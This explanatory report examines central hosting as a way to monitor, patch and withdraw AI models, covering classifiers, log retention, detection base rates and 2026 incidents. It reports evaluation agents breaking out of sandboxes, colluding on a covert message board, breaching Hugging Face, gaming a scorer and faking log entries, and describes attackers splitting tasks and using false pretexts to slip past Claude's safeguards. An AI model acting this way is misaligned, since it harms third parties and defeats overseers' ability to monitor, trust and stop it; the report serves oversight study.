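# Central hosting of AI models as a means to monitor, patch, roll back and withdraw them

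## What central hosting is and what it is said to guarantee

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, whose values are set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model to produce outputs, a process called inference. Most people who use the models behind ChatGPT or Claude never have a copy of the weights. They type into an app, which sends the text to a distant server that runs the model and returns an answer. The party whose servers run the model is the host. This is usually the developer, but sometimes a cloud company or a large customer. Outside programs reach a hosted model through an API (application programming interface), which accepts requests and returns outputs without providing the weights.

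Central hosting means that all running copies of a model sit on servers the developer controls. After release, the developer can still monitor how people use the model and restrict who may use it or for what. The developer can also patch the model. A patch is any change meant to fix a fault in a model already in use, from a new line of instructions to retrained weights. Finally, the developer can roll the model back, which replaces the current version with an earlier one, or withdraw it, which ends access for all users.

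Developers and researchers often cite the control that central hosting gives a developer as a reason to worry less about faults that surface after release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), for example, states that the developer of a closed model can update safety filters, revoke API access, monitor usage or shut the system down.

### The path of one request

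When a customer types a question into a shop's help desk that runs on a hosted model, the shop's program sends the question to the host with a key that identifies the shop's account. The host can already refuse service at this point by capping the number of requests, suspending the account, or admitting only businesses it has vetted. But it can't identify the customer from the key. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lets businesses attach a hashed ID for each end user (a scrambled code that stands for a person without naming them) so that it can pinpoint violations more precisely, but the ID is optional.

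Before the customer's question, the model receives a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that takes precedence over whatever the customer types. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) ranks system instructions first, followed by the outside developer's instructions, the user's, the model's own earlier text, and anything a tool returns. A host can change the system prompt from one request to the next. Anthropic describes doing so in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). When an automated check detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the company can immediately add instructions to steer the response.

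Classifiers perform these checks. They are smaller models that screen requests or outputs and can block them. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, classifiers run on every user request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 and cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results. Text that the customer never typed can therefore trigger a block.

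The host also controls which weights run when the shop's program requests a model by name. Hosts commonly keep snapshots, which are fixed, named versions of a model that they can serve again later. For example, OpenAI lists a GPT-5 snapshot dated August 7, 2025. A host can also send a request to a different model. When a biology classifier fires on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's system re-routes the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic has changed this step without users having to install anything. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, and that biology-related re-routing fell by about 85% in the company's own tests.

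Before it answers, the model may call a tool to do something like search the web or run code. A model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act as well as answer, is called an agent. The host can observe and cut off a tool that runs on its own machines. For example, before Anthropic launched a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it built in an option to disable the tool for accounts showing signs of misuse. When the tool belongs to someone else, the host can see what the model sends and what comes back, but it doesn't control what the outside service does with the request. That service keeps its own records under its own rules.

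A classifier can stop an answer while it is being sent to the customer. The host also keeps a log. By default, OpenAI retains abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These may include prompts, responses and classifier results, though approved customers can have their content left out. Once the customer has read an answer, the host can do nothing about that text.

If the shop had instead downloaded the weights and run the model itself, it would hold all of these control points. It could also remove the safety filters. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that anyone with the weights, the architecture and the technical background can write inference code that leaves them out. Giving the model new dangerous abilities is harder, since that takes a suitable dataset, computing power and skill. The shop would not necessarily need unusual hardware to run a model. The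 smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which the company published as open weights (weights that anyone may download, run and alter), fits in 16 GB of memory. OpenAI concedes that after such a release it can neither add safeguards nor revoke access.

### How hosting became a safety measure

OpenAI's path to central hosting began with an experiment in publishing. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cites concerns about misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse. The company first released a version with 124 million weights, followed by one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. It called this staged release, and paused between versions so that researchers could study each one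 before the next came out. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) lists minimal evidence of misuse among the reasons for releasing the larger versions.

Staged release, which OpenAI used for GPT-2, gives a developer time before it releases the next model, but the developer cannot recall the models it has already released. Other people can also build the same model. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, recounts that one independent researcher announced he had replicated it and meant to publish the result. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far but added that it could not be aware of all threats. That caveat deserves some weight, because a developer has no logs of what people do with weights on their own machines.

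In June 2020, OpenAI changed course with GPT-3 and offered access only through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. First, selling access would pay for its research. Second, the models were too large and expensive for most organisations to run. Third, an API made it easier to respond to misuse, whereas with an open-source model "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications". The company started with a private beta, reviewed each application before it could go live, and said it would cut off uses such as harassment and spam.

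OpenAI (2024) later offered a supporting example in a comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration. It said that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It argued that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without any contact with the developer. The reasoning is sound, but the evidence is weaker, because it comes from a company that sells access to its models and shows only that the hackers could no longer use them, not that their operations stopped.

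Hosting also protects only while the model's weights stay secret. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

The theory came from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), which defines structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user. The first aim is to prevent the user from using the system harmfully, whether on purpose or not. The second is to prevent the user from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. The first aim depends on the second, because even a carefully built safeguard does little good if the user can retrain the model without it.

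Shevlane's argument starts from the fact that model weights are both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use. Developers who worry about a model tend to treat it as information and ask how much of it to share. Shevlane thinks no amount is right, because users get either too little to run the model or enough to run it for any purpose. His example is Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT, which was published without the last piece of code needed to produce text because its makers feared offensive output. Users could not run it unless they found substitute code online, and then they could use it without restriction. Information is also easy to pass on and impossible to take back. Developers can avoid these problems by letting people use the model without giving them the weights. They can then limit access and later revoke it, as with a keycard that opens only some rooms in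 a building. Shevlane therefore counts GPT-3 as an early example of structured access, but not GPT-2, because a smaller model is less capable for good and bad uses alike, and nothing stopped anyone from modifying it.

One objection to central hosting is that it concentrates power in developers with a commercial interest in how their models are used. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that open release lets each person use a model freely but gives them no say over how others use it. That may be right, but where no outside body sets the rules, the company that earns money from a model decides whether to restrict or withdraw it.

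In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) applied the idea to incident response, borrowing from cybersecurity. They sort a host's possible actions into five kinds: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing capabilities or features, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting the model down. They say this scheme applies only where the developer or another upstream party controls access, and they consider such restrictions largely unenforceable for open-source models.

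### The five conditions

The argument is that a fault found after release will do little lasting harm, because the host can deal with it. This conclusion follows only if all of the following are true.

1. Someone notices the fault.
2. Someone with the authority to act decides to do so.
3. The action reaches every running copy of the model.
4. The action works, in that it removes the fault or stops the harm.
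5. People can repair the harm done in the meantime.

Central hosting by itself guarantees only one of them, the reach of the action, which it secures by definition. It helps with noticing because the host has logs, although O'Brien and colleagues warn that developers may face more data than they can handle and that skilled attackers, or advanced models themselves, may evade monitoring. It makes a decision to act possible but does not make one likely, since a company that pulls a model risks its reputation and revenue, its customers may depend on the model, and a less careful competitor may gain. Hosting also does not ensure that a patch works, which depends on engineering. Repair depends almost entirely on the kind of harm, since a host can correct future answers but cannot retrieve a stolen file.

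None of the five conditions concerns how the model learned, so the reassurance does not come from language models as such, even though the hosted models most people know learned in large part by imitating human text. OpenAI's models show that how a model was trained does not determine whether its developer can withdraw it. GPT-2 learned only to predict the next word of web text, and anyone can download it. GPT-3 learned in the same way, but OpenAI kept it on servers under its control. The reasoning model o3 also went through reinforcement learning, in which a model's own attempts earn rewards, and OpenAI serves it through the API. The gpt-oss models went through similar reinforcement learning, as OpenAI notes, but anyone can download them. Because of where the weights are, OpenAI could withdraw GPT-3 and o3 but cannot withdraw GPT-2 or gpt-oss. The same test applies to a model that goes on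 learning in use, but one must also ask where the newly learned weights end up.

### A rough measure of what is at stake

A small formula shows how much depends on reach. It is an illustration and not an estimate of any real incident:

harm = r × [c × T + (1 − c) × L]

Here r is the harm per day if all copies of the faulty model are running. Coverage, c, is the share of running copies that the host can change or stop. The response time, T, is the number of days from the first harm until the host stops it, including the time to notice, decide and act. L is the number of days that copies beyond the host's control stay in use. The left-hand term inside the brackets accounts for harm from copies the host can reach, and the right-hand term for harm from the rest.

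If r is 1, one unit is the harm all copies together do in a day. Suppose the host can reach 90% of copies and takes four days to respond, while the others run for a year. The copies within reach contribute 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 units, and the rest contribute 0.1 × 365 = 36.5. The total is about 40, and 91% of it comes from the 10% of copies the host cannot reach. In the table, coverage and response time vary, while L stays at 365 days.

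| Coverage | Response time | Total harm (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 days | 40.1 |
| 90% | 0 days | 36.5 |
| 91% | 4 days | 36.5 |
| 99% | 4 days | 7.6 |
| 100% | 4 days | 4.0 |
| 100% | 30 days | 30.0 |

At 90% coverage, an instant response prevents no more harm than one extra percentage point of coverage would. Speed matters more than coverage only above roughly 98.9% coverage, where the two terms are equal. Under full central hosting, the harm depends only on response time, and a host that takes a month to respond allows seven or eight times as much harm as one that takes four days.

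The totals depend heavily on L, which is a guess about other people's behaviour. If the owners of uncontrolled copies replaced them within 30 days, the total in the base case would drop from 40 units to 6.6. The formula also treats all copies alike, although someone planning misuse has good reason to choose a copy that nobody monitors. It assumes that the host's action works, and it leaves out repair. A daily rate also doesn't suit harm that happens all at once. If an agent deletes a company's only copy of its records in the first hour, responding within four hours prevents no more of that harm than responding within four days.

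## How a host monitors a live model

The response time in the formula starts at the first harm, so it includes every day before anyone notices. Hosts try to shorten that time with several layers of monitoring. Automated checks screen each request as the model answers it, and other software later searches stored conversations for patterns. Investigators link accounts that belong to one operator, follow up on outside reports, and read some of what the software has flagged. Almost all the monitoring after the live screening depends on the host having kept records.

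### From live screening to human review

Live screening works best on material that somebody has already identified. To catch images of child sexual abuse, a host computes a hash (a short code derived from the file) for each upload and compares it with the hashes of known images. OpenAI (2025) combines classifiers for text, images and audio with blocklists from outside bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) covers 15,079 reports that the company sent to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new images.

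Classifiers do much worse when the harm lies in the user's purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes researchers in state-supported programmes who used Claude to redesign toxins. The researchers described largely therapeutic aims, but the work could have produced either painkillers or poisons. Anthropic's biology classifier let most of this work through because Anthropic had built the classifier to stop novices from making known weapons. The company eventually banned the accounts for evading its limits on where people may use Claude. It concludes that no classifier can reliably identify a user's intent in such fields.

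Other attacks become visible only when the host compares many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Each attempt looks minor alone, but the attack is obvious to anyone who can see the whole series. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as a reason to store prompts and outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic publish how long they keep such records, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives the rule for its most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

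| Record | How long the host keeps it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default abuse logs | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or third parties from harm |
| OpenAI API, zero data retention | No prompts or responses in abuse logs, except images flagged as possible child abuse |
| Fable and Mythos models, default | At least 30 days |
| Consumer chats with Claude that automated systems flag as violations | Up to 2 years |
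| Safety scores for those flagged chats | Up to 7 years |

A 30-day record is most useful against an attacker who works quickly. If someone prepares an operation in March and carries it out in May, the host may have records of only the May activity, unless its software flagged something in March.

Stored records also let investigators connect accounts. OpenAI describes a Russian-language operator who ran several ChatGPT accounts through proxies, intermediate servers that hide where traffic comes from. Sometimes the connection starts with an outside report. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) ties a cluster of accounts to hacking groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had already described. At least one of the accounts was registered with an email address that reportedly also sent phishing messages. Security firms and victims see effects that never reach a host's servers, but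 usually after the harm has begun.

An account is also a poor guide to who is using the model. One Claude account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller and served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with the model within days. One of them used it for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on poxviruses. In another case, criminals stole a company's API key and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, and their requests looked to the host like those of a legitimate customer.

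Human reviewers can weigh context that software misses, but hosts limit what they are allowed to read. Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers open stored Fable and Mythos conversations, for example after an automated flag, and records each access in a log that reviewers cannot alter. Reviewers also have limited time, and most of what reaches them may be harmless.

### Why rare harm is hard to find

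Suppose users have 100 million conversations a day with a model, and 100 of them are harmful. A detector with 95% recall flags 95 of those. If it also wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand (a false-positive rate of 0.1%), it raises about 100,000 false alarms a day. Only about one flag in 1,050 is correct, even though the detector classifies about 99.9% of all conversations correctly.

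The host can run a slower, more careful check on only the flagged conversations. If this check also has 95% recall and wrongly passes on 1% of the harmless ones, it removes 99% of the false alarms and misses 5% of the harmful conversations that were flagged.

| | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 95 | About 100,000 | About 1 in 1,050 |
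| Detector and follow-up check | About 90 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 12 |

If a person needs ten minutes to review each flag, handling a day's flags from the detector alone takes nearly 2,100 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. Adding the follow-up check reduces that to 23 reviewers but raises the number of missed cases by about five a day, to ten.

These figures are invented, and they assume that the follow-up check's errors are independent of the first check's. In practice, both stages may misjudge the same conversations, such as one about a novelist's realistic bomb plot. An attacker can also design a prompt to pass both. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which attacks built to break each layer in turn defeated several layers of safeguards. A host can only estimate its true recall, for instance by planting test conversations, because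 it cannot count the cases it missed.

Counting flags by account makes it much easier to tell attackers from harmless users. Suppose the 100 million conversations come from 5 million accounts with 20 each, and the host investigates only accounts with at least three flags in a day. If false alarms were random, about six harmless accounts would reach that threshold, and an attacker with 20 harmful conversations almost certainly would too. In practice, false alarms cluster on certain accounts, such as that of a professional security tester, who may trigger the same classifier all day. An attacker can also stay below the threshold by spreading the 20 conversations over 20 accounts, unless the host can link them.

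The 95% recall also assumes that a single conversation contains enough evidence of harm. Skilled attackers try to make sure that it doesn't.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

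The group got past the live safeguards in two ways. Its software divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password, that looked legitimate on their own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their sustained activity, which peaked at several operations per second, eventually exposed them.

Over the next ten days Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It published a report on the operation on 13 November. It also improved its cyber classifiers and began work on detecting autonomous attacks earlier.

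Anthropic does not say when the first intrusion took place, so nobody can calculate the full response time from its report. Even the ten days were long compared with the pace of the attack. In one example, Claude took two to six hours to enter a database with stolen credentials, copy its contents and sort them by intelligence value. A human operator then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the result. Claude also created a hidden account in the victim's system that would let the attackers return without using Claude. Anthropic found signs that the group had given other teams its access, which banning Claude accounts does not remove.

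The case shows that monitoring across requests can catch what live screening misses, but not how often it does so. All the figures come from Anthropic, which could observe only the group's use of Claude and names no victims. A similar campaign that worked more slowly might not have stood out.

### What the number of bans shows

Few enforcement cases resemble GTG-1002. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, 1.45 million in the second half, and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions). An Anthropic study of malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 analysed only 832 banned accounts.

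The jump does not mean that misuse grew eightfold in six months. Anthropic's 2026 editions list breaches of its regional limits among the grounds for a ban, but the 2025 edition does not. Resellers also create thousands of accounts and replace those they lose, so many bans can come from one operator. OpenAI has instead counted malicious networks, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* puts its total at more than 40 since 2024. Neither measure shows what share of harmful use the host found.

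Appeals give a partial measure of mistaken bans. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about one for every nine or ten appeals. The reversals were 0.4% of all bans in the period, but the true error rate could be higher, since some people who wrongly lose an account will open another or go elsewhere instead of appealing.

### What a host cannot see although it runs the model

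Some business customers have contracts for zero data retention, under which the host keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request. Live classifiers still run, but the host has no prompts or responses to analyze later. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing checks for these customers assess each interaction separately. OpenAI reserves the right, after written notice, to retain and review a particular customer's flagged content when it needs to investigate a severe risk.

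When Anthropic introduced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it required 30 days of data retention for them on every platform, though it still offers zero retention for its earlier models. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* reports that the company had expected the requirement to be unpopular with customers. It was, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* points out that Anthropic depends on those customers for most of its revenue. Anthropic later let eligible businesses temporarily use Fable without retention for their own internal applications while it finished a new system.

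Selling a model through other clouds can split the records among several companies. Customers can reach Claude directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic applies its retention rule on all of these platforms, but stored data from Amazon's Bedrock service or Google's equivalent stays with that cloud company. An operator with accounts on several platforms therefore leaves evidence in several places, and investigators can compare it only if the companies have arranged for this.

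Confidential computing goes further and hides data from the host while the model is running. The processor keeps a program and its data in an encrypted area of memory that even the server's owner cannot read. It can also produce a signed statement of which program is running, which a customer can check before sending any data. A host that serves a model this way can build a classifier into the protected program and release only its verdicts. The host can still turn the service off, but if something goes wrong that the classifier was not designed to catch, nobody at the host can read the conversation.

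Even a host with complete logs may see only part of an operation. In April 2026 Anthropic investigated a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone they met was human. Over two weeks, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for more than 4,700 invented people, who talked with at least 25,000 real people. A different company's model suggested replies for the studio's human workers, and another model produced profile pictures. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made its money. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a similar division of labour, in which a probable Russian influence operation used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models.

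### The case for keeping the host out

A law firm that pastes a client's papers into a model may breach its duty of confidence if the host's staff can read them. Banks and drug companies face similar rules about non-public information and safety reports. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that businesses also objected to letting another firm hold their data, because they would have to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts. Stored conversations can also leak, and governments can demand them.

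The base-rate example strengthens this case, because even with the follow-up check, reviewers would open about 1,000 harmless conversations a day to find 90 harmful ones. The harmless conversations would come disproportionately from doctors, security researchers, novelists and others whose legitimate work resembles misuse.

Both companies now propose to search for patterns without letting their own staff read the content. With OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, software examines related interactions in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys only the customer holds. OpenAI learns the type and severity of a problem, and the customer receives the full alert. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can also keep the records in the customer's cloud account. Automated systems check a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and stolen credentials, and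 send their flags to the customer's staff.

These designs suit a bank whose key has been stolen, since the bank knows what its own employees were doing and wants to stop the thief. But they would work poorly for the dating-app studio, because a flag sent to the studio would only warn it. Both companies reduce that risk by limiting the arrangements to eligible customers. Their announcements explain how the systems work but give no detection rates, so it is too early to say how much a host gives up by adopting them.

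### When the model itself misbehaves

So far the search has been for people with bad intentions, who leave signs such as false identities, stolen cards and repeated attempts to get round a refusal. When the model is at fault, the customer may be honest and the account may show none of these signs. OpenAI cites an agent that keeps working after its user has told it to stop. There may also be no outside customer, as when OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that distributes AI models, during a test in July 2026.

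For this kind of fault, the host needs to know what the agent did and what the user wanted. A log may show that an agent deleted a folder, but often only the user knows whether it was supposed to. The agent's own summary is weak evidence. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. An investigator has to compare such claims with the results the tools returned, some of which may exist only on other people's systems.

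A host that catches a spy learns about one operator, but if it confirms that a model ignores instructions to stop, every copy of that version probably has the same fault, and banning an account won't help.

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, which gives a host evidence that it lacks in most fraud investigations. Software or people can check this text for signs of trouble, which sometimes appear there but not in the answer. In a small number of the dating-app exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some where users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still replied in character.

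A model's written reasoning is useful evidence only as long as training has not made it misleading. Bengio and colleagues warn that if developers give a model feedback based on its reasoning, the model may learn to hide the suspicious steps and still produce the bad output. For instance, if training penalises written plans to cheat, a model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing the plan down. A model may also do something harmful without describing it in its reasoning.

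As of late 2026, a passage in a model's reasoning that describes a plan to evade a control justifies an immediate investigation, but reasoning that shows nothing suspicious is only weak evidence that the model is behaving safely. Researchers are also trying to detect unsafe behaviour from a model's internal computations, a method that would not depend on what the model writes.

An agent can finish a harmful action before anyone has read the reasoning behind it, so some developers require the user to approve the agent's plan before it acts. The user knows best what the agent was supposed to do, but a user who approves dozens of plans a day may stop reading them.

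## How long developers took to notice harm in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face is probably the best-documented test so far of whether a developer can catch and stop its own models. OpenAI had every advantage that central hosting offers. All the agents ran on its servers, customer privacy didn't limit what staff could read, and the company had records of the agents' written reasoning and actions. In the earlier formula, coverage was 100%, so the harm depended only on response time.

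The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI uses such tests to learn what a model could do before deciding which safeguards it needs. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may be impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The others ran with reduced safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers.

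### From the first sign to the last checkpoint

The first signs came in late May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised inside a shared store of software packages. The team also saw cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the package store to exchange messages and move through the network. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

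A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the store, which went down late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator access. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found and brought up a rebuilt version early on 6 July. By then two groups inside OpenAI had seen the message board, but the leaders handling the July incident did not know about it or understand why it mattered. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

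The attackers first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's production servers at 04:38 on 11 July and continued the intrusion until 13 July. They ran commands on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

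OpenAI's alert of 19 July was about agents that were now attacking the company's own research systems, and nothing at first connected this to Hugging Face. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI staff, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it already had, because its attacker had used them.

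OpenAI had to find everything that was still running. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs on 19 July and had blocked new ones by the next day. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using that family of research models and locked away the weights. On 25 July the company stopped all training and inference for the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint (a copy of a model's weights saved during training) that came from the same family and had been receiving little traffic.

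| From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| First confirmed internet access through the store, 26 May | Security incident opened, 5 July | 40 days |
| Alert and advice not to stop the run, 27 June | First secrets taken from Hugging Face, 11 July | 14 days |
| Rebuilt store online, 6 July | Agents back on the internet, 8 July | 47 hours |
| First secrets taken from Hugging Face, 11 July | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | 8 days 7 hours |
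| First secrets taken from Hugging Face, 11 July | OpenAI links the attack to its agents, 20 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI's alert, 19 July | Responders begin stopping runs, 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI links the attack to its agents, 20 July | Last known checkpoint shut down, 29 July | 9 days |

The most damaging failure was one of judgement. The monitoring worked on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, and the responders correctly identified what the agents were doing but let the run continue. Stopping it that day might only have delayed the attack, however. OpenAI interrupted its cyber evaluations in early July, and after it restarted them the agents got out again in about a day. A pause would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to work out why agents kept building message boards and looking for the internet.

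OpenAI's eventual response did nothing to limit the harm to Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged when it disclosed its role. The attack had also been weakening, because many of the agents' runs had simply ended by the morning of 12 July.

The response of 19 July stopped an attack in progress, but the agents were able to do a lot in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stopped runs. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors used by OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took administrator control of a research cluster. At Hugging Face, they had gone from a single machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

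Central hosting let OpenAI shut down any copy of the model on its servers, but only if it knew the copy was there. The checkpoint found on 29 July was still in use six days after staff had reported the whole family shut down. OpenAI does not say that this checkpoint did any harm. A large developer may have many versions of a model running in different experiments at once, so an up-to-date list of running copies is as important for a shutdown as the power to stop them.

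### OpenAI's defence and the independent findings

OpenAI replies that it had switched off the safeguards its customers get, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. It has since tested those safeguards on the incident and reports three results:

- Its cyber classifiers would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym work as unsafe.
- With the system prompt and surrounding software of its commercial products, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside their task can fall by a factor of more than 100.
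- Its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions before an agent takes them, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

These results make a repeat through an ordinary customer account less likely, but OpenAI calls some of them preliminary. The first was also almost certain, because ExploitGym's tasks involve hacking from the start and a classifier that blocks hacking should catch them. It is weak evidence about an agent that begins with an innocent task and breaks into something along the way. If the hundredfold reduction in the second result had applied evenly to the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would have remained. Even that few could matter, because a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the others.

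OpenAI also had software for monitoring its models' reasoning, but had not run it on these evaluations. The company says the current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing. However, OpenAI reached this conclusion after studying the incident and, in the process, improving its monitors' ability to catch this kind of behaviour. A day's notice is also less than the two weeks the June alert had given.

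A change to the rules for responders may therefore matter more. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff decided that a true alert did not justify a stop. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause if someone had classed the alert as one of the most severe. The company is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.

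The agents' behaviour was examined by two outside groups, METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the message board. The investigators found that some 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. Over 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack joined in quickly, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had obtained by cheating.

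The investigators also found that at least a fifth of the agents showed interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, which matters to any host that relies on logs. Some developed a way to appear to run one command while running another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries of this kind. The agents' reasoning showed that they wanted to deceive the scorer, not the people at OpenAI. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts. All the fakes found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out that they had missed subtler ones.

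The findings of Wijk and colleagues support OpenAI's account of what the agents did, but not its claims about safeguards. By agreement with OpenAI, the investigation did not examine how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended or how well the company responded. It concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so it did not cover the warnings in May or the alert of 19 July. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI supplied the data and could redact non-public information. There was also so much text that they had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

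### Other cases in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July led Anthropic to review its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs. Within a day, Anthropic had found six runs in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left them with access.

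In the most serious of the three incidents, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as their fictional target, and obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. PyPI's automatic defences removed it after about an hour, but it had already run on 15 real systems. Anthropic held the full transcript but learned of the incident only from the July review. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

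In the Australian case, OpenAI gave an agent a question about public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. The agent got past blocks on the Medicare statistics portal and viewed non-public files. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the breach to 18 June and OpenAI's discovery of it to 11 August. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that the portal held aggregate figures and no patients' medical histories, and that the government's systems had also failed to detect the breach.

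| Case | Act | Discovery by developer | Notice to victim | Publication | Act to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | 9 days |
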